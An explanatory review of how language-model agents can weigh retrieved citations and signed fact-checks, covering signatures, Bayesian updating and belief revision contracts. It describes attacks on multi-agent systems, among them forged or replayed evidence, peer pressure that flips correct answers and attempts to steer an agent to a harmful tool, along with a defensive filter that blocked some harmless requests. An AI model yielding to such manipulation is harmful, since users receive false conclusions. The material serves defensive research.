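# Retrieved Citations and Signed Fact-Checks as Evidence for Language-Model Agents

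## What retrieved snippets, citations and signed fact-checks are

An agent is a program, built around a language model, that can search, run code, call other services and exchange messages with other agents, as well as write. Many of the claims it receives come with support, such as a retrieved snippet or a fact-check result. A retrieved snippet is a passage that a search step returned from a document, with a pointer to that document. A fact-check result is a verdict on a stated claim from a person, an organisation or an automated checker, sometimes with a cryptographic signature. Both are evidence records, which are structured items that include a source and time and that a program can check. The practical problem is deciding when such a record should change the agent's conclusions.

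*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) describes an agent that has to judge a news claim and thinks it is probably true. Another agent writes, "Everyone agrees it is False." Later, a peer sends a passage from a document, or a signed verdict, that contradicts the claim. For example, the claim might be that a town's mayor resigned on Monday, and the passage might be from Tuesday's local paper, reporting that the mayor's office has confirmed she is still mayor.

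Both messages support the answer "false", and the appeal to agreement may well sound more certain than the newspaper. They differ in what the receiver can check. In Alqithami's format, a retrieved snippet carries a source identifier, the passage, fingerprints of the passage and its web address, a time and a signature. A record of a fact-checking tool's output holds the tool's name, a fingerprint of the query, the answer and the time. A program can test each of these fields. "Everyone agrees" has no such fields, and the receiver cannot find out who "everyone" is, whether they looked anything up, or whether they copied from one another.

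Agreement among ten people who looked into a matter separately is still good evidence, often better than one newspaper. But it is good evidence because they looked separately, and the message alone doesn't show that they did. Alqithami suggests that a designer who wants a source's identity or reputation to count should also put it in a checkable record.

Language models do not reliably make this distinction. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six models questions, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked each question again. A plain request to double-check overturned 10.3% of initially correct answers, the inserted lines overturned 66.5% with no speaker named, and the same wrong answer presented as a "retrieved reference" overturned 80.4%, although no such document existed. These were small open models, of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and larger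 ones may be more resistant. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models of 27 billion parameters or more went along with wrong peers 7.1% of the time when no peer supported their answer, compared with 27.8% for models of 4 billion or fewer. But resistance to peers may not carry over to text that looks like a source.

### From a question to a cited answer

Most retrieved snippets reach a model through retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the results along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole process. Nearly every step involves decisions about trust, though these mostly go by other names.

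Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts a collection of documents into passages and stores them in an index. Whoever picks the collection decides what can serve as a source, and the way the documents are cut determines what each passage contains. A window of fixed length, for example, can separate a statement from the qualification that follows it. Tang and colleagues observe that nothing at this stage can show whether the documents were cut well, because the questions are not yet known.

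The next step is to write the query. In an agent, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, whereas the designer of a fixed pipeline decides in advance when and how it searches. Some systems search only when the model reports that it can't answer unaided. This takes little compute, but models are poor judges of where their knowledge ends. Other systems have the model write a hypothetical answer and look for text resembling it, since documents look more like answers than like questions. The query's wording greatly affects which pages the search returns. An agent that has just read "everyone agrees it is false" may search for "mayor denies resigning" and find different pages than it would with "mayor resignation". Alqithami points out that social pressure can influence the search in this way even when every record it returns is genuine. The damage is hard to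 notice afterwards because the system still produces an answer, though a worse one.

The search step then compares the query with the indexed passages by shared words, similarity of meaning, or both. To compare meaning, a model turns each text into a list of numbers and the program compares the lists. Word matching can miss a passage that uses "stepped down" when the query uses "resigned". Matching by meaning handles this but is often less reliable for rare names and identifiers. Neither method measures truth, so a false report of the resignation can resemble the query as closely as a correct one.

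Ranking reorders the candidates, still by relevance to the query, often using a second model that compares them more carefully. Only the top passages are then given to the language model, because models make poor use of very long inputs. The system in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps twenty ranked passages per query for later analysis but gives the model only five, so the model would not see a paper's correction if it ranked sixth.

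If a system explicitly prefers some sources over others, it usually applies that preference when choosing passages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a step that removes duplicates, prefers recent or specialist sources, and bundles each passage with its source, address and date. Dropping the source, address and date saves a little space but makes later checking much harder. Some systems also grade the passages at this point. Corrective RAG, one of the methods Tang and colleagues cover, refines plausible material and searches the web when the material is poor.

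The model usually reads the question and the retrieved passages together in one prompt, with no separate step for accepting or rejecting passages. The weight each passage gets depends on the model's training and on everything else in the prompt. A tester who scores only the final answer cannot tell whether the model ignored a passage or the search never found it.

Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations, which link particular statements to particular passages. A citation lets the reader look up the passage, but it does not guarantee that the passage supports the statement or that it influenced the statement at all, since a model can answer from memory and attach a source that looks suitable. The basic pipeline also does not establish that a passage is unaltered or true.

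### Hashes, signatures, entailment models and belief states

Four devices come up repeatedly in attempts to add the missing checks.

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. If the text changes, so does the fingerprint. Under SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. An agent that holds the newspaper's original fingerprint can therefore detect that somebody has deleted the word "not" from the passage. A fingerprint sent with the passage gives much weaker protection, because whoever changes the text can compute a new one.

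A digital signature closes that gap. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The newspaper signs the fingerprint of its article, and a forger without the key cannot produce a signature that passes. The receiver still has to know that the key belongs to the newspaper. C2PA, an industry coalition, develops a standard for recording the history of media files, and its check therefore includes whether the signer is on a known list of trusted signers.

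The guarantee depends on the strength of the underlying mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement did not name the schemes. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. Three days earlier, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US security agencies also saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the National Security Agency was pressing operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to quantum-resistant methods faster. For signed evidence records, this is mainly a reason to choose the newer schemes, especially where a signature must remain secure for years.

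An entailment model compares the meaning of two texts and labels the first as supporting the second, contradicting it or not settling it. If the second text is "the mayor resigned on Monday", the model should label "the mayor's office has confirmed that she remains in post" as contradicting it and "the mayor spoke to reporters on Monday" as not settling it. Alqithami's design turns the possible answer into a plain sentence, runs a fixed version of such a model on the snippet and that sentence, and accepts a label only if its score passes a threshold. The label then gets its own signature, which identifies the checker and what it checked but does not guarantee that the label is correct.

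A belief state is the set of probabilities over possible answers that the agent system stores and acts on. In the mayor's case, it might assign 60% to "resigned" and 40% to "did not resign". In Alqithami's scheme, a program outside the language model stores these probabilities and updates them by rules that the designer published beforehand. They need not match anything inside the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used models' activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its output, as a proxy for what agents privately believe, and found that agents that had yielded to a majority still represented their original premise. A rule on the stored belief state governs what the system does but does not determine what the model would say if asked again.

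### Four questions about a record

With these devices, an agent can check a record it receives against four questions, ordered roughly from the most mechanical to the most difficult.

A record is authentic if the stated source issued it and nobody has altered it since. The receiver can verify this with hashes and signatures, provided the keys are safe and the receiver knows whose they are. A missing signature proves little, because most true statements are unsigned, and C2PA warns against assuming that unsigned material is less trustworthy.

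To be **applicable**, a record must be recent enough and concern the same claim and case that the agent is judging. Suppose the third agent sends a fact-checker's signed verdict of "false" on a rumour from last March that the mayor had resigned. The signature passes, and the verdict may have been right in March, but it has no bearing on a claim about this Monday. Alqithami calls resending old records "replay" and distinguishes it from forgery, since the sender has faked nothing. Binding each record to a time and a particular claim lets a program reject one that is too old or belongs to another case.

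**Does it support the claim?** The text, taken at face value, has to give good reason to accept the conclusion it is offered for. Tuesday's paper might read, "The mayor's office declined to comment on reports of her resignation." That sentence is authentic, current and about the right event, but it doesn't establish whether she resigned. An agent may still record it as a denial. A program can no longer decide by comparing fields; a person or an entailment model has to read the passage, and both make mistakes.

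**Is the passage true?** Suppose the paper did print the plain denial. The passage is genuine, recent and relevant, and it clearly contradicts the claim. It is still wrong if the mayor handed in her letter late on Monday and her spokesman had not heard. The agent cannot discover this by inspecting the record. It needs a second source that does not depend on the same spokesman, or some knowledge of how often this paper and this office are right.

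W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), the web standards body's format for signed sets of claims, states explicitly that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." Alqithami formally makes the same distinction, defining applicability by checks that a program can run and truth by the correct answer, which the program does not have. People and models are more likely to go wrong when reading the result, because a display that marks a record "verified" after the authenticity check alone can lead them to assume that all four questions have been answered.

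No single kind of research covers authenticity, applicability, support and truth. Technical standards address authenticity, and they help with applicability insofar as they attach times and identifiers. In attack studies, researchers test both by forging records or replaying old ones, and the results also bear on truth when the attacker plants a false page that is otherwise genuine. Evidence on support comes mostly from controlled tests, in which researchers compare a model's labels for pairs of passages and statements with people's labels, and from audits of search products, in which someone reads the cited pages. Evidence on truth is the scarcest because it requires questions with known answers or a fact-checker's record over many verdicts. Theorists take the answers on all four as given, with their uncertainty, and work out how far a belief should move.

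## How far a checked record should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 60% that the mayor resigned amounts to odds of 1.5 to 1. When evidence arrives, the receiver multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

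new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the likelihood ratio for a diagnostic test as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. People who disagree about how likely a claim was to begin with can still agree on this ratio if they know how often such evidence turns up when the claim is true and when it is false.

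Suppose a fact-checking service returns "contradicted" for 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. (The figures in this example and its variations are illustrative.) The verdict is nine times as probable for a false claim, so its ratio against the claim is 9. An agent that started at 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing by 9 leaves odds of about 0.17, which is a belief of about 14%. An agent that started at 95% has odds of 19 to 1, and the same verdict lowers its belief only to about 68%. Both agents have responded correctly, though the second still thinks the mayor has probably resigned. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent ignored what it read.

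A checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the ratio. A more cautious service might contradict 30% of false claims and 1% of true ones. On an even mix of true and false claims, it would sort about 65% correctly, compared with 90% for the first service, yet its "contradicted" verdict would have a ratio of 30. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, define reliability in terms of this ratio, as 1 − q/p, where p is how often a source makes a report when it is true and q is how often it makes the report when it is false. A source with q = 0 gets the top score however many cases it misses. But the cautious service's silence is weak evidence, raising the odds that a claim is true by a factor of 1.4, compared with 9 for the first service.

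### What authentication buys

The ratio of 9 applies only if the verdict came from the checker and concerns this claim. Suppose instead that 20% of the records reaching the agent are forged, planted or about another case, and these always read "contradicted". The agent will then see "contradicted" for 92% of false claims (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) and 28% of true ones (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). The ratio drops to about 3.3, and a belief of 60% falls only to about 31%.

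A better checker can't do much about this. Even with a perfect checker, the agent would see "contradicted" for 20% of true claims because of the bad records, so the ratio could not exceed 1/0.2, or 5. If a share r of records is bad in this way, the limit is 1/r. Checking records for authenticity and applicability lowers r and so raises the limit, but it doesn't remove the checker's own mistakes.

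| Share of bad records | Ratio with the 90%/10% checker | Ratio with a perfect checker | Where a 60% belief ends up with the 90%/10% checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2 | 46% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 5 | 31% |
| 5% | 6.2 | 20 | 19% |
| 1% | 8.3 | 100 | 15% |
| none | 9 | no limit | 14% |

With the ordinary checker, cutting bad records from 20% to 5% makes a large difference, but cutting them from 1% to none makes almost no difference, because by then the checker's own 10% error rate accounts for most of the remaining error. At that point, improving the checker would help more than improving the signatures.

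How far a record should move a belief also depends on which verdict it gives. If forgers send only "contradicted", a record that reads "supported" must be genuine and keeps its full ratio of 9. An agent that knows which answer an attacker wants can discount only the verdicts that favor that answer, but it will often not know.

Courts faced the same problem with DNA evidence, where some experts at first testified that false positives were impossible. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, argued that even a small false positive probability can matter a great deal. Suppose one person in a billion would match a specimen by chance, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in a thousand comparisons. The reported match has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, and a rarer profile would hardly change it.

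### Two verdicts from one report

If a second checker with the same error rates investigates separately and also returns "contradicted", the two ratios multiply to 81, and a belief of 60% falls to about 2%. But if both checkers passed on the conclusion of the same news report, the second verdict adds no evidence, so the ratio is still 9 and the belief should fall only to 14%. The agent can't tell from the signatures which case it is in, because both verdicts are authentic either way.

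Even partial copying greatly reduces the value of a second check. If the second checker copies the first checker half the time and otherwise works independently, the likelihood ratio for the pair is about 15.5, much closer to the 9 for one check than to the 81 for two independent checks.

Bovens and Hartmann illustrate independence with a murder inquiry. One witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but this adds little support if the witnesses have conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest. On their account, a source is independent if it learns the fact it reports only by observing it, and is not influenced by other sources' reports or the facts behind them. Two fact-checkers who never speak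 to each other can still fail this test if both start from what the mayor's spokesman said.

The simplest kind of dependence is one record arriving twice. Alqithami notes that a time limit does not stop an agent from counting the same record repeatedly before it expires, and suggests removing duplicates, using an update rule that has no further effect when repeated, or keeping a ledger of records already used. Content hashes will catch exact copies, but not two newspapers' rewrites of the same agency story.

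When checkers can share a fault, additional agreement can weaken the evidence. If the ordinary checkers have a 1% chance of a common fault that makes every verdict read "contradicted", and otherwise err independently, one such verdict has a ratio of 8.3, two have 41, and three have 67. The ratio then falls, to 36 for ten verdicts and 13 for twenty. Without the fault, twenty checkers who each miss 10% of false claims would all catch a false claim only about 12% of the time, so as more checkers agree, their unanimity is more likely to result from the fault.

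Lachlan Gunn and others made a similar argument about witnesses at a police line-up. In *Too good to be true*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the writer finds their conclusions mostly reasonable but a bit exaggerated, and suspects that they depend heavily on an assumption of independence. In the checker example, at least, that assumption is what makes the ratio fall. If some false claims are so easy to spot that every checker catches them, unanimity about those claims is unremarkable and the ratio need not fall, though it still cannot exceed 100.

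### Requiring several signatures

A designer can require several services to vouch for a record before the agent may use it. Alqithami analyses a rule that needs signatures from at least k of K named validators, counting repeated signatures from one validator once. If an attacker compromises each validator independently with probability p, the chance of obtaining k attestations to a false assertion is at most the probability that k or more of the K are compromised:

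Σ C(K, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j), summed from j = k to j = K

Here C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j validators from K. With five validators, a threshold of three and p = 10%, the bound is about 0.9%. If an attacker who can get three signatures always uses them, the likelihood ratio can be at most about 117, compared with 10 for a single validator.

If all five validators run the same software and one flaw opens them all, the risk stays at 10% and the ceiling stays at 10. Even a 2% chance of a shared flaw, added to the risk of independent compromises, brings the total to about 2.8%. A sixth validator running the same software would do little to reduce that total, because most of it comes from the shared flaw.

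The bound also makes the strong assumption that honest validators never sign the false assertion. If each honest validator independently made that mistake 10% of the time, the chance of three false attestations would be about 5%. Alqithami states that the bound does not cover shared sources, correlated errors or honest validators who have been deceived, and in his own synthetic study the scheme was vulnerable to correlated errors. A higher threshold can also delay a justified change of belief when few validators have checked the assertion.

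### Witnesses of unknown reliability

These calculations need error rates, but an agent often knows almost nothing about a source. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) treats a source's reliability, its independence, and the plausibility of what it reports as parts of one problem. In the book's basic model, an unfamiliar source is either fully reliable or a randomizer, whose answers have no connection to the truth. Each report then changes the agent's beliefs about both the claim and the source.

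Suppose the agent is 60% confident that the mayor resigned and gives a new source a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random. If the source reports that she did not resign, the agent's belief in the resignation falls to 33%. Its trust in the source also falls, to 44%, because the report contradicts what the agent thought more likely. If a second, independent source of the same kind then gives the same answer, belief in the resignation falls to 14% and trust in each source rises to 57%. Trust rises because two reliable sources always agree, while two unreliable ones agree only half the time, so the agreement is some evidence that the sources are reliable. If the second source had copied the first, trust in the first would have stayed at 44%.

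Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. Suppose two such sources name the mayor's successor from ten equally likely candidates, and an unreliable source picks a name at random. If both give the same name, its probability rises from 10% to 93%, and trust in each source rises from 50% to 85%. If they instead agree on a yes-or-no question, the probability of their answer rises from 50% to only 90%, and trust in each source to only 60%. The report that was less plausible at first ends up more credible, which *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of the same book, calls "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

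Philosophers disagree about how much weight surprise deserves here. Erik Olsson criticised L. Jonathan Cohen's account of corroborating testimony, and Bovens, Fitelson, Hartmann and Snyder replied with a better model and a defence of Cohen. Olsson accepted that the model was an improvement but rejected the defence. The successor example suggests why both sides have a case. A name's improbability helps only because an unlikely name is also less likely to come up twice by accident. If the chance of an accidental match stayed the same, a less likely name would be less credible.

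Sources may also report different parts of one story, for example that the mayor wrote a resignation letter, that the council accepted it and that her deputy has taken office. Bovens and Hartmann derive the probability that the whole story is true after n independent reports:

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the reported statements are false, and x is q/p, the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate. For sources like the ordinary checker, x is 1/9. Suppose the prior probability is 20% that all three statements about the mayor are true, 10% that exactly one is false, 10% that exactly two are false, and 60% that all three are false. The reports raise the probability that the whole story is true to 94%. Three unrelated rumours that also had a 20% chance of all being true would reach only 80%. The related statements gain more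 because one is unlikely to be false while the others are true. But a competent forger will also produce a story that fits together, and the formula does not apply to three snippets that one person planted.

An agent that judges sources by whether they agree with its existing beliefs can also be manipulated. If it is 95% sure that the mayor resigned, its trust in a new source that reports the resignation rises from 50% to 66%. A deceiver can therefore build trust by repeating popular opinions before sending the one false report that matters. To guard against this, the agent needs to judge sources partly on cases where it learned the truth by other means.

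### When nobody knows the probabilities

Such cases are scarce, which is the main practical objection to the approach. The 90% and 10% in the example would have to come from a service's verdicts on many claims whose truth later became clear. A new service has no such record, and neither does an old one on an unfamiliar topic. The share of forged records is even harder to estimate because successful forgeries go unnoticed. An agent that multiplies by a made-up ratio of 50 gets a precise number that no evidence supports.

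One reply is to limit how far any single record can move the belief. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, observed that a single likelihood ratio near zero or infinity can overwhelm all the other observations. He proposed setting an upper and a lower limit and replacing any ratio outside them with the nearer limit. He showed that this gives the best worst-case protection against two kinds of small error in the assumed probabilities. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, extended the result for one of these kinds of error to cases where the probabilities under one hypothesis are less certain than under the other. That would suit a designer who has tested a checker on many false rumours but few true reports. For this kind of error, the limits are reciprocals, such as 4 and 1/4, if the probabilities under both hypotheses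 are equally uncertain. For some other ways of describing the error, no test with this guarantee exists.

Alqithami also recommends bounded updates, in the form of "capped log-odds steps". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* shows, so a limit on the step is a limit on the factor. His worked example uses a fixed factor of 4 in either direction. After a "contradicted" verdict, this lowers a belief of 60% to 27%, while the full calculation gave 14% with no bad records and 31% with a fifth of them bad. It lowers 95% to 83%, while the full calculation gives 68% and 85% in the same two cases. For each starting belief, both methods lead the agent to the same yes-or-no conclusion. With the ordinary checker, the factor of 4 is no larger than the evidence warrants as long as bad records make up less than about 14% of the total. A designer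 can plausibly judge whether the share is below that level without knowing it exactly.

The drawback of the cap is that strong evidence gets no more weight than moderate evidence. The mayor's signed letter might deserve a ratio of 1,000 but would get 4. The agent at 95% would need three independent contradictions before its belief fell below 50%. Huber noted that the few discordant observations may be the best clue that the model needs improving, so a system that caps such records should probably also flag them for a person to read.

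A designer who caps each record's effect still has to make two judgements. The first is which way the evidence points, since a capped update from a source that is usually wrong still goes in the wrong direction. The second is whether the records are independent, as Huber's and Gül's results assume. Five copies of one verdict, each capped at a factor of 4, multiply to 1,024, so a single cap should cover all the records from one origin.

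An agent that chooses when to stop searching can keep looking until the results happen to favour one answer. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) develops tests that limit the rate of false alarms to a chosen level no matter when the search stops, even if an adversary has corrupted a limited part of the data.

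## Rules that let only checked evidence change an agent's belief

An agent may not change a belief by the right amount in response to a record, even when that amount is known. In Alqithami's scheme, a program called the gate stores the belief and enforces a belief revision contract, a set of rules for which kinds of evidence may change the belief and by how much.

### What a contract contains

A contract lists conditions, such as "a valid record contradicts the claim", and gives each one an update rule that turns the old belief into a new one. A priority order determines which rule runs when several conditions hold, and a fallback applies in rounds when none do. The designer publishes all of this before the first message arrives, so nobody can adjust the conditions after seeing the evidence.

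In each round, the gate works through the same steps:

1. It collects every evidence record in the incoming messages.
2. It sets aside any record that fails its validity checks, for example because the signature is wrong.
3. It works out which conditions hold.
4. If none holds, it applies the fallback.
5. Otherwise it takes the highest-priority condition, picks out the valid records that satisfy it, confirms that they do, and runs the update rule.
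6. It logs the inputs, the decision and the new belief, including in fallback rounds.

The log entry for an accepted update includes a certificate that names the rule and the records that satisfied its condition. The gate must test the condition against both those records and everything that arrived. For example, a single contradicting snippet satisfies the condition "more records contradict the claim than support it", but the condition fails if three supporting snippets also arrived.

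If the gate checks only that a suitable record exists and lets the agent supply the new belief, the agent could present a genuine snippet and drop its belief from 60% to 1%. To prevent this, the gate in Alqithami's default design stores the belief and calculates the update itself. Alternatively, the agent can calculate the update and attach a cryptographic proof that it applied the right rule.

For fact-checking, he sketches a contract that ranks a checking tool's signed verdict above a retrieved snippet. A "contradicted" verdict lowers belief by a large but limited amount, and a "supported" verdict raises it by a limited amount. A recent snippet that contradicts the claim lowers belief by less than a "contradicted" verdict does. Only the highest-ranked rule runs, so if a "supported" verdict and a contradicting snippet arrived in the same round, the snippet would be ignored. No rule in the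 sketch lets a snippet raise belief.

Because designers can't foresee every kind of evidence, Alqithami suggests a low-priority "surprise clause" that responds to valid records of an unexpected type by leaving the belief unchanged or weakening it. He also recommends limiting how many records the gate checks per round, because an attacker could otherwise overload it with genuine but irrelevant records.

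### The example in numbers

Alqithami's worked example has two conditions, that a valid record contradicts the claim and that a valid record supports it, and contradiction has priority. The fallback mixes the old belief with an even split:

new belief = 0.9 × old belief + 0.05

The agent starts with a belief of 0.60 that the claim is true. "Everyone agrees it is False" arrives with no record attached, so neither condition can hold, and the fallback gives 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.59. In the next round a peer sends a snippet that passes the checks and carries the label "contradicts". The gate now applies the rule for contradiction, which divides the odds by 4:

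p / (p + 4(1 − p)) = 0.59 / (0.59 + 4 × 0.41) ≈ 0.265

The top answer changes from "true" to "false", and the certificate names the snippet.

The appeal to agreement made almost no difference here, since the snippet alone would have had nearly the same effect, but it can matter more in other cases. A single contradicting record would not flip an agent whose belief is at 95%. But if four rounds without evidence come first, the fallback lowers its belief to just under 80%, and the same record then lowers it to 49%. The log shows a genuine snippet behind the flip, even though the snippet would not have caused it without the earlier rounds.

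A fallback that leaves the belief unchanged avoids this problem, and Alqithami's conditions allow it. But the agent then stays just as confident in an answer that every peer disputes. The weakening version has another drawback, since it also reduces confidence that came from earlier checked records. He treats the rate of weakening as a policy choice.

### What the rules guarantee

The guarantees depend on these assumptions. Every condition must require at least one valid record, and the fallback must never change the top answer or raise its probability. The gate must apply the rules correctly and reject any certificate that names no records. The list of possible answers must stay fixed.

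Under these assumptions, Alqithami proves that no number of messages without valid records can change the top answer or increase confidence, meaning the probability of the top answer. The proof is that without a valid record, no condition holds, so the gate applies the fallback. The 0.9 formula shrinks the gap between any two answers by a tenth and keeps their order, and the same reasoning applies in every later round. Therefore, messages without valid records cannot bring a group of agents to confident agreement on a wrong answer unless that agreement already existed.

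Every change to the top answer also has a certificate in the log. The fallback cannot change that answer, so any change must have come from an accepted update, and the log holds the certificate for that update.

To rule out any influence from wording or prestige, we must also assume that the conditions and update rules ignore who sent a record and what text surrounded it. Two agents with the same contract and starting belief will then end with the same belief if they receive the same valid records in the same rounds, whatever else they read. A rule that accepts records only from one trusted colleague breaks this guarantee, even if every record is genuine.

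Alqithami shows that the first guarantee holds only if a fallback that runs without evidence preserves the top answer. Requiring evidence in every condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a rule that always runs and moves the belief halfway towards an even split, such as from 80% to 65%, never changes the top answer or raises confidence.

None of these results establishes that the answer is true. An agent that starts at 60% on the wrong answer keeps that answer no matter how many uncited corrections it receives, and Alqithami acknowledges that an overly strict contract can preserve the mistake permanently. The results also do not establish calibration, meaning that claims held at 60% turn out true about 60% of the time. The fallback lowers a belief by a formula that does not account for how often such beliefs are right.

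A wrong starting belief is corrected only if someone finds a suitable record and the gate recognises it. If a valid record arrives every round and the gate independently misses it 80% of the time, the average wait is five rounds. Missed records delay learning but do not weaken the guarantees about talk.

### Tracing a first mistake

When an agent starts with the right answer and later abandons it, the log narrows down the possible causes. Alqithami proves that at least one of five causes must be present. An example of this error is an agent that changes its belief from "resigned" to "did not resign" when the mayor did resign on Monday.

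| Cause | How it could happen here | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong execution | A supporting record arrives, but a bug runs the update for contradiction | Recalculate the update from the log |
| Faulty certificate | The gate accepts a snippet whose signature failed | Repeat the gate's checks |
| Stale or mismatched record | The gate accepts last March's verdict on an earlier rumour | Compare the record's date and claim with the case in hand |
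| False record | The paper prints a denial from a spokesman who had not heard the news | Find out what really happened |
| Bad update rule | A rule treats any statement from the mayor's office as a denial, and the office announces a press conference | Test the rule on cases with known answers |

The argument works by elimination. If the gate's arithmetic was correct, the fallback cannot have caused the flip, so the gate must have accepted some records. If the certificate was sound and those records were current, relevant and correct about the answer, the update rule is the only remaining possible cause of the flip.

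The "false record" category covers more than false statements. It includes forgeries that pass the signature check and statements that an entailment model mislabels, such as "the mayor's office declined to comment" labeled as a denial. It also includes true statements that the gate treats as evidence against the correct answer. The log may therefore show that the problem lies in the evidence without showing whether it came from a stolen key, the entailment model or the source's own statement. More than one of these causes can be present. The classification does not apply to an agent that was wrong from the start.

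*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives a simpler breakdown of error for a related system, in which agents check documents against requirements, for example whether a software vulnerability report is ready for investigation. The designer fixes the combinations of checks that would justify each conclusion, and a separate program refuses a conclusion until the agent has completed a combination that justifies it. If that program and its display work properly, the chance that a user sees a wrong conclusion is at most the chance that the requirements are wrong plus the chance that the program accepts a wrong check result. A developer can test these two sources of error separately and work on whichever is worse.

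### Limiting the size of an update instead

The worked contract divides the odds by 4 whether the snippet comes from an established newspaper or from a little-known blog on the approved list. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a graded alternative, the Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System, in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. For each belief, the system stores a strength, an uncertainty, the supporting evidence, the source's reliability and a score for vulnerability to manipulation.

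A language model reads each message and proposes a change of belief. The system checks the identifiers, signatures and times, and traces the sources back to their origins, so three articles based on one press release share a single origin. It then caps the change, in either direction, at

B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Here Q runs from 0 to 1 and combines verified support, source reliability, independence and consistency. The uncertainty about the claim is u, and r measures pressure in the message, such as urgency, appeals to authority or unsupported repetition. The designer sets the overall scale, η.

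For illustration, suppose η is 1 and u is 0.2. A newspaper report with Q = 0.8 and no pressure can move the belief by up to 64 percentage points, so a proposed drop from 60% to 14% is applied in full. An urgent anonymous post with Q = 0.3 and r = 0.5 can move it by at most 12 points, from 60% to 48%. That still flips the answer because the belief falls below 50%. A cap on the size of changes therefore gives little protection to beliefs near 50%. A minimum value for Q can block the weakest evidence.

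The factor for uncertainty is questionable because an agent that knows nothing about a claim (u = 1) could not change its belief, however good the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, an undecided agent should usually change its belief more than one that is nearly certain.

The system can accept a change, reduce it, reject it, or hold it for verification while suspending any action based on it. It also keeps a history and compares the accumulated change with the accumulated evidence, so that many small updates cannot add up to a larger change than the evidence warrants. The system can give weight to agreement among agents to the extent that it appears independent and well supported, whereas a contract gives it no weight unless somebody puts it in a checkable record. But the cap depends on the scores being right, and Li and colleagues do not prove any guarantees comparable to the contract's.

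They tested a prototype in three settings. In the first, a model answered 1,013 deceptive requests involving images and text, and an automatic judge rated 67.9% of its direct responses unsafe. The system reduced unsafe responses to 8.2% of cases and wrongly blocked 25 of 1,013 harmless cases. A simpler yes-or-no check by a language model reduced unsafe responses to 3.7% but blocked a quarter of the harmless cases. Moving the system's threshold produced a similar trade-off, with 1.8% unsafe responses and 18.7% of harmless cases blocked. Two automatic judges agreed on only about 82% of ratings, so small differences mean little.

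In the second test, an attacker tried to make an agent choose a harmful tool. The unprotected agent did so in 6.5% of 400 cases, and the agent protected by the system never did. A plain list of trusted tools worked equally well, so this result is little evidence that tracking beliefs helps.

The third setting gives the best evidence for the design. Over four rounds, attackers repeated claims from a common origin, gradually shifted what a trusted source said, or built up more commitment than the evidence supported. The unprotected agent accepted unsafe updates in 74 of 240 cases, and a list of verified sources reduced this to 24. The full system accepted no unsafe updates and blocked none of the 219 harmless updates that the agent had approved. Without the checks on shared origins and accumulated change, the system accepted unsafe updates in 74 cases again. Li and colleagues removed the two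 checks together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

These tests mainly cover manipulation. The researchers counted unsafe responses, harmful tool choices and unsafe updates, but did not measure whether the agent reached the right answer to a factual question. The harmless updates included well-supported corrections from trusted sources, which is some evidence that the system allows learning. But a newspaper that honestly prints the spokesman's mistake shows none of the pressure or coordination that the system checks for. Li and colleagues leave the truthfulness of sources to separate evaluation.

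### Whether gates entrench early mistakes

The main objection to a gate is that it protects whatever the agent believed first. Suppose the agent misreads the date on an old article and concludes that the mayor has resigned. A colleague correctly points out that the article is from last year, which the agent could confirm by looking again. But the colleague's message contains no evidence record, so the gate applies the fallback and the agent keeps its mistaken belief.

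Corrections of this kind are common. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) distinguished answer changes prompted by peers' messages from those that models made on reflection alone. Of the peer-driven changes, 295 went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Blocking all these peer-driven changes would have left the models with 54 fewer correct answers. In a different set of discussions that Alqithami analyzed, blocking every change prevented 327 harmful changes and 249 beneficial ones, a net gain.

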